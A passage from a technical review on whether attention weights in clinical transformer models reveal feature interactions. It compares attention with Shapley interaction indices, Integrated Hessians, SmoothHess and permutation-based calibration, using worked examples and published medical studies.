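Reporting how often a link appears across networks is more informative. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, so a random pair would rank among the top five in about 4% of networks. If a pair ranks that high in 80 of 100 networks, random initialization is clearly not the cause.

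Such a pair could still result from chance patterns in the patients, because all 100 networks learned from the same table. To test this, researchers can train each network on a new sample of patients drawn from the table with replacement, so that some patients appear several times and about 37% are left out. This matters especially for interactions, because few patients may have both features. In repeated samples of Kim and colleagues' sepsis data, the number of patients with both ventilation and atrial fibrillation, estimated at 28, would usually range from about 18 to 38, and an interaction that depends on a few unusual patients would appear in some networks but not others.

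*Is Attention Interpretation?* proposes combining several networks to reduce the risk of misleading attention. Averaging their attention maps removes some of the variation due to random starts. But the average doesn't describe any individual network, so a hospital that uses only one still needs an explanation of that network. If some networks link lactate to ventilation and others link it to oxygen, the average map shows two moderate links, which could look like a single model that uses both.

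An attention weight between two features that is stable across retrained models also does not show that the features interact. A hundred copies of the additive network at the start of this section would all have a weight of 0.9 between lactate and age and a mixed difference of zero.

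## Comparing attention with direct measures of importance and interaction

A network computes attention weights at an intermediate step, so researchers must infer how they affect the prediction. Other methods avoid most of that inference by changing a patient's features and measuring how the output changes. Most of these methods work on transformers, so researchers can apply them to the same network and patients as an attention map and check whether the results agree. The published comparisons described below examine single features rather than interactions.

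### Attention and the importance of single features

Two common yardsticks are SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline patient, such as one with average values, and moves all features gradually to the real patient's values. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where x is the patient, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1 along the way. The scores add up to the difference between the two patients' outputs. If a model multiplies two yes/no features and the patient has both, each feature gets a score of 0.5, as it does with SHAP.

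In an early comparison from 2021, Gorishniy and colleagues used rank correlations to evaluate the FT-Transformer's attention-based feature ranking alongside a ranking from integrated gradients.

In March 2026, Fan and colleagues compared explanation methods using MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records. They predicted death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each task they trained a recurrent network called StageNet, StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer. They then applied six explanation methods, as well as random scores, to about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

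The score for each explanation combined the two measures of faithfulness introduced earlier. Here, comprehensiveness is the drop in predicted probability after removing the relevant features, and sufficiency is the drop after removing the irrelevant ones. The score was comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), so drops of 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Gradient-weighted attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, works only on networks with attention, so it could be tested on six of the nine combinations of network and task. It beat integrated gradients in four of them, SHAP in five and random scores in all six. Most of its losses came from the transformer that predicted length of stay, which was right only 24% of the time, compared with 58% or 59% for the other two networks. Some established methods did poorly, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around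 each prediction and lost to random scores in three of the nine combinations.

Gradient-weighted attention was also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with SHAP.

Gradient-weighted attention clearly outperformed random scores, but its win over integrated gradients is not convincing, because if the two methods were equally good, it would still win at least four of six independent comparisons about a third of the time. The result supports using attention to measure the importance of single features once gradients have corrected it. Fan and colleagues did not test raw attention weights, so the result does not support using them, and the gradients may account for most of the method's performance. Each score belongs to one feature, so the result is not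 evidence about interactions between pairs of features.

*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026) compared attention with SHAP on hourly records from 40,336 intensive care patients, using a network that predicts sepsis up to six hours ahead. Both methods emphasised heart rate, mean arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate. They gave partly different results for glucose, white blood cells, respiratory rate and temperature. SHAP tended to give more weight to laboratory values, while attention sometimes gave more weight to vital signs, which are recorded more often.

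Taparugssanagorn and colleagues write that disagreement between attention and SHAP does not mean the model has failed. They are right, but the disagreement does count against attention as an explanation of the output. If temperature gets moderate attention but has little effect on the predicted risk, its attention weight does not measure that effect. They accept this distinction, and treat SHAP as describing contributions to the output and attention as describing emphasis inside the network.

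The attention weights also reflect only part of this network's computation. A convolutional network processes the measurements first, and removing the transformer blocks lowered the F1 score only from 0.454 to 0.442. The paper describes the tokens as patches of a time-by-variable grid in one place and as single variables in another. If they are patches, a weight may not correspond to a single variable.

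### Removing one feature, the other, and both

To measure an interaction directly, we can remove feature i, remove feature j, and remove both. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, write the result as

δᵢⱼ(T) = f(T with i and j) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T),

where T is the set of other features that stay in place. This is the mixed difference, with "present" and "absent" as the two values of each feature.

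Suppose a model predicts that a patient's log-odds of death are 1.2. The prediction falls to 0.7 without age, 0.3 without lactate and 0.1 without either. The mixed difference is 1.2 − 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.3, so lactate and age together raise the predicted log-odds by 0.3 more than the sum of their separate effects.

A trained network needs a value in every column, so "removing" a feature means replacing its values with a substitute, such as their average. The network then recalculates everything, including its attention weights, so the test captures interactions wherever they arise, such as in the feed-forward layers or through softmax.

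The test takes little compute for most clinical tables. With sixteen features, each patient needs one prediction with all features present, 16 with one feature removed and 120 with two removed. For the 521 patients in Kim and colleagues' sepsis table, this comes to about 71,000 predictions. Testing three-way interactions requires another 560 predictions per patient and an eight-term sum like the one given earlier for three yes/no features.

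### The Shapley interaction index

The removal test can give different answers depending on which other features are in place. The Shapley interaction index averages over all the possibilities. For n features it is

Σ_T [t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × δᵢⱼ(T),

where the sum runs over every set T of the other features and t is the number of features in T. The weights add up to 1, and each size of T gets the same total weight.

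With two features, the only T is the empty set. Its weight is 0! × 0!/1! = 1, so the index equals the mixed difference. In the earlier example of a disease with two risk factors, the index for a person with both is 0.09 on the probability scale.

With three features, T is either empty or contains the third feature, and each case has a weight of one half. In the earlier softmax example, the mixed difference of raised lactate and age over 70 was −0.114 without a ventilator and −0.063 with one. If "absent" means normal lactate, a younger age and no ventilator, the index for lactate and age in a patient with all three features is the average of these two values, −0.09.

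Calculating the index exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features. Thirteen features have 8,192 subsets, so the 303 patients in the Cleveland heart dataset would require about 2.5 million predictions. At the speed Rathod and colleagues report for their FT-Transformer, that would take several minutes. With thirty features, each patient has more than a billion subsets, so researchers have to use a random sample. The index can also measure interactions among three or more features, but this takes more computation.

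Clinical researchers already use Shapley-based interaction plots with other kinds of model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used them in *An interpretable machine learning model using routine clinical indicators* to show pairwise patterns in a random forest that predicts sepsis in children.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients twice. The first application gives the importance of lactate, and the second measures how much age contributes to that importance. For two different features the score is

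(xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

The integrals accumulate the second derivative between the baseline and the patient. All the scores, including each feature's score with itself, add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the patient and the baseline.

In the earlier example of the product of two features, where the patient has both and the baseline has neither, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere. The score is therefore the integral of αβ, which is ½ × ½ = 0.25. The score is the same in the other direction, and each feature also gets 0.25 with itself. The two scores for the pair add up to 0.5, which is half the mixed difference of 1. Integrated Hessians can rank pairs, but its scores are not on the same scale as mixed differences.

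Integrated Hessians can reveal effects that single-feature scores miss. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present, integrated gradients gives the same scores to a patient with both features as to a patient with neither. Integrated Hessians finds a negative interaction in the patient with both, because the two effects cancel.

ReLU consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve, after training. Without this step, a transformer's second derivatives could still reveal interactions from softmax, but not those that arise where a ReLU switches on.

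Integrated Hessians measures interactions only between pairs of features. It is slower than other methods when there are few features but faster when there are many, because a graphics processor can calculate the second derivatives in parallel. Janizek and colleagues estimate that even approximating the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 samples with 500 features.

They also used the method on the Cleveland data, with 298 patients and an ordinary feed-forward network. The network had learned that ST depression during exercise matters less when many major vessels are visible on fluoroscopy. This is plausible, since many visible vessels already indicate a high risk. It had also learned interactions of sex with maximum heart rate and with the number of visible vessels.

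Rathod and colleagues' attention map for the same dataset instead linked the vessels with exercise angina, and ST depression with the thallium scan. The two results are compatible because they come from different networks and Janizek and colleagues show only selected interactions. Applying Integrated Hessians to the FT-Transformer would show whether its attention map highlights the pairs of features that interact in that network.

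In a second medical example, Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 samples to predict how patients' leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. Integrated Hessians showed a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, which means the drugs work less well together than their separate effects suggest.

To check this, they used measurements of each drug on its own, which the network had never received. For each drug, they divided the dose needed in the combination by the dose needed alone, then added the two ratios. If 10 units of either drug alone kill half the cells, and 4 units of each do so together, the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. A sum below 1 means the drugs reinforce each other. Interaction scores were higher in the samples where the drugs reinforced each other (p = 0.0002). None of the clinical attention studies described earlier tested a pair of features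 against outside measurements in this way.

### SmoothHess

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, deal with the corners of ReLU differently. They leave the network alone and smooth its output by averaging over slightly altered copies of the patient. If δ is a random change drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ² for every feature, the matrix of interactions is the average of

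δ · ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ / σ²,

where ∇f holds the gradient for each feature. The entry for age and lactate shows whether the effect of lactate tends to rise when the random change makes the patient older. If it does, the two interact.

The method needs only ordinary gradients. With d features, each altered copy adds a d × d table, which is easy to handle for sixteen features but burdensome for tens of thousands. Like Integrated Hessians, the method measures only pairwise interactions.

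The choice of σ determines how far from the patient's values the method can detect an interaction. For example, the unit ReLU(lactate + age − 1) bends where lactate + age = 1. If both features are coded 0 or 1 and the patient has a 1 for each, the interaction is 0.21 with σ = 0.5 but practically zero with σ = 0.1, because the bend is then too far away. The mixed difference, which compares the four possible patients directly, is 1. For yes/no features, this comparison is simpler and easier to interpret.

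Torop and colleagues applied SmoothHess to spirometry, a test in which a patient breathes out forcefully into a device. Their network estimates how much air a patient can expel in one second from recordings that quality control had rejected because of coughing. In one recording, the first half second interacted most strongly with the moments when coughing interrupted the breath. They show only two recordings, which illustrate the method more than they test it.

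### Neural Interaction Detection

Tsang and colleagues read interactions from the weights of a trained feed-forward network, without using any patients. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, looks at each unit in the first hidden layer. For a group of features I, the strength of the interaction at unit r is

zᵣ × min |Wᵣⱼ| over the features j in I,

where Wᵣⱼ is the weight from feature j to the unit and zᵣ measures how strongly the unit can influence the output. To get zᵣ, the method multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adds up the products. If a unit has weights of 2 on lactate and 0.5 on age, and zᵣ is 3, the strength is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The method uses the smallest weight because a unit that ignores one of the features cannot combine them. It then adds up the strengths over all units.

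After training, this method takes very little computation, and it handles interactions of any order. On ten artificial functions with known interactions, it scored a random interacting pair higher than a random non-interacting pair 92% of the time, compared with 72% for a traditional analysis of variance. The real datasets in the study were not medical.

Like attention weights, these weights can be large even when the features don't interact. For example, a network that computes ReLU(lactate + age) − ReLU(−lactate − age) always outputs lactate + age, which is additive, but the method gives the pair an interaction strength of 2. Tsang and colleagues reduce a related problem by adding a small separate network for each feature to model that feature's individual effect.

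Janizek and colleagues point out that the method cannot be used on networks with self-attention. A researcher could train a feed-forward network on the same table and compare its interactions with the transformer's attention map. But disagreement might only mean that the two networks learned different functions.

### How large a score can arise by chance

A flexible network will fit some noise, so its interaction scores will not be exactly zero even if the outcome is perfectly additive. Researchers therefore need to know how large a score to expect without any interaction. Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2022) designed a test for this in *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning*.

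Their network first combines all the SNPs in a gene into one number and then combines the genes. They measure interactions between these gene numbers with a version of the Shapley interaction score that gives every subset the same weight. Unlike the attention scores of Graça and colleagues, which rank single SNPs, each score belongs to a pair of genes. The test has five steps:

1. Train a second network that can only add up the effects of the genes.
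2. Subtract its predictions from the real outcomes. The remainders contain any interactions, along with noise.
3. Shuffle the remainders among the participants and add them back to the additive predictions. The new outcomes keep the single effects of the genes but have no real interactions.
4. Train the full network on the new outcomes and calculate all interaction scores.
5. Repeat the shuffling and training, and compare the original scores with the scores from the shuffled data.

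Step 3 distinguishes this test from simpler ones, which shuffle the outcomes or train on the shuffled remainders alone. Both methods remove the single effects, so the network learns very different gene numbers and its chance scores are far too small. In simulations, the simpler tests declared most pairs significant, including pairs with no interaction, while the new test gave false alarms at about the expected rate.

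Cui and colleagues applied the test to cholesterol levels in 424,389 participants of UK Biobank, a British health study. They examined 65 genes, which form 2,080 pairs, and three outcomes: "good" HDL cholesterol, "bad" LDL cholesterol and total cholesterol. They found 19 candidate interactions at a false discovery rate of 10%, so about 17 should be real.

They then tested the candidates on 4,620 people in a separate Finnish study. That was too few people to train a new network, so they checked whether the interaction patterns from UK Biobank explained differences in cholesterol that the genes' individual effects did not. Nine of the 19 candidates passed, compared with about one expected by chance. The nine cover eight different gene pairs, because one pair passed for both LDL and total cholesterol.

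The interactions increased the explained variation by only 1.3% on average. A standard regression with a product of one SNP from each gene found just six of the 19 in UK Biobank. But that method was generally better at detecting interactions in the same data, and Cui and colleagues recommend their network as a supplement to it. They chose genes with known effects on cholesterol, so they would have missed interactions between genes that have no effect of their own.

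The same procedure could calibrate a clinical attention map. Researchers would train the transformer on outcomes with shuffled remainders and record both its attention maps and its interaction scores. If the maps link lactate and age just as strongly when the outcome has no interactions, the link in the original map is not evidence that the two interact. Retraining a small clinical network 50 or 100 times is feasible.

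### Baselines and impossible patients

Direct measures also have weaknesses. One is that their results can depend on the choice of baseline. The earlier model, for example, raises an alarm only if lactate is high and the patient is on a ventilator. If the baseline patient has normal lactate and no ventilator, the mixed difference for a ventilated patient with high lactate is 1. If the baseline patient is also on a ventilator, replacing the patient's ventilator status with the baseline value changes nothing, so the mixed difference is 0.

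Averages are a poor baseline for yes/no features. In Kim and colleagues' table, 171 of the 521 patients were on a ventilator, so the average is 0.33, a value no patient can have. An FT-Transformer that looks up a learned vector for each category has no vector for 0.33. Janizek and colleagues instead use many real patients from the training data as baselines and average the results.

Correlated features cause a harder problem. If we lower systolic blood pressure from 120 to 80 and leave diastolic pressure at 85, the systolic pressure is below the diastolic, which is impossible. The network will still return a number, but its training gives us no reason to trust it. A large mixed difference may therefore come from inputs that no patient could have.

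One remedy is to fill in the missing features with values that fit the known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) does this to measure the importance of single features. For every subset of features, they estimate the average prediction among patients who share the known values. Training a separate model for each subset has usually been the most accurate method, but it is slow. TabPFN can make the estimates without retraining, and it was the most accurate method in most of their tests.

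For interactions, however, this remedy can do harm. Suppose two yes/no features are identical in every patient, half of the patients have them, and the model simply outputs the first. For a patient with both, the average predictions are:

| Known features | Unknown feature filled in independently | Unknown feature filled in to fit the known one |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
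| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Mixed difference** | **0** | **−0.5** |

If a model ignores the second of two features, the two do not interact in the model. Filling in realistic values can still produce a nonzero interaction score when the second feature reveals the first, because the score then reflects dependence between the features. To find out what the network computes, it is better to fill in values independently, or to change only the two features, and then check how many of the altered patients are realistic.

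### When the measures disagree with each other

Two direct measures can give different scores for the same network and patient without either being wrong. Suppose a model outputs the product of three yes/no features, the patient has all three and the baseline has none. The score for the first two features is then:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Removal test with the third feature absent | 0 |
| Removal test with the third feature present | 1 |
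| Shapley interaction index | 0.50 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.33 |
| Integrated Hessians, in each direction | 0.11 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose the Shapley–Taylor index as an alternative. It gives more weight to small sets T, so that the scores for single features and pairs add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline's. In this example, each of the three pairs gets one third of the output. The Shapley interaction index gives them 1.5 in total, although the output is only 1.

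The choice of index can change how feature pairs rank. If the same model also had a separate two-way interaction of 0.4, the pair involved would rank above the pair formed by the first two features under the Shapley–Taylor index, but below it under the Shapley interaction index.

Janizek and colleagues compared several measures on artificial data with five features and known interactions. When the outcome was a sum of products, Integrated Hessians and the Shapley interaction index ranked the feature pairs perfectly across the whole dataset and almost perfectly for individual samples. When the outcome was a sum of minimums and maximums, both still ranked the pairs perfectly across the dataset, but their rank correlations with the true values for individual samples fell to 0.31 and 0.27. Rankings over many patients are therefore more trustworthy than a claim about one patient.

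### What a comparison with attention could establish

A fair comparison would use the same network, patients and output, such as the log-odds, for both attention and interactions. For each pair of features, researchers would average the absolute value of the mixed difference over patients, so that positive and negative interactions do not cancel. They would then check whether pairs with stronger attention weights also have larger interactions. None of the clinical studies discussed earlier compared the pairs on an attention map with interaction scores from the same network.

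A high correlation would be good evidence that the map is useful for that network, but it would need a control. Important features often receive high attention from every token, and they may also tend to have larger interactions. Attention could match the interaction scores only because both follow the importance of single features. A simple check is to rank each pair of features by the product of their importance scores. If this ranking predicts the interactions as well as attention does, the feature-to-feature weights add no information about interactions beyond what the importance scores already provide.

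If a pair of features has strong attention but a mixed difference near zero, researchers should first try several baselines and pairs of values, because an interaction between age and lactate, for example, may appear only at high lactate. If the difference stays near zero across the realistic range, the attention map is wrong about that pair, because the mixed difference is what defines an interaction.

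If a pair of features has weak attention but a large mixed difference, the attention map has missed an interaction. Recalculating the interaction with the attention scores held constant, as Nguyen and colleagues did, would show how much of it comes from changes in attention.

Whether or not attention agrees with the direct measures, the comparison does not settle whether the features interact in patients. Janizek and colleagues similarly warn that their own method will find confounded interactions in a network trained on confounded data. Testing for an interaction in the disease itself requires new patients, as in the Finnish cholesterol data, or new measurements, as in the leukaemia cells.
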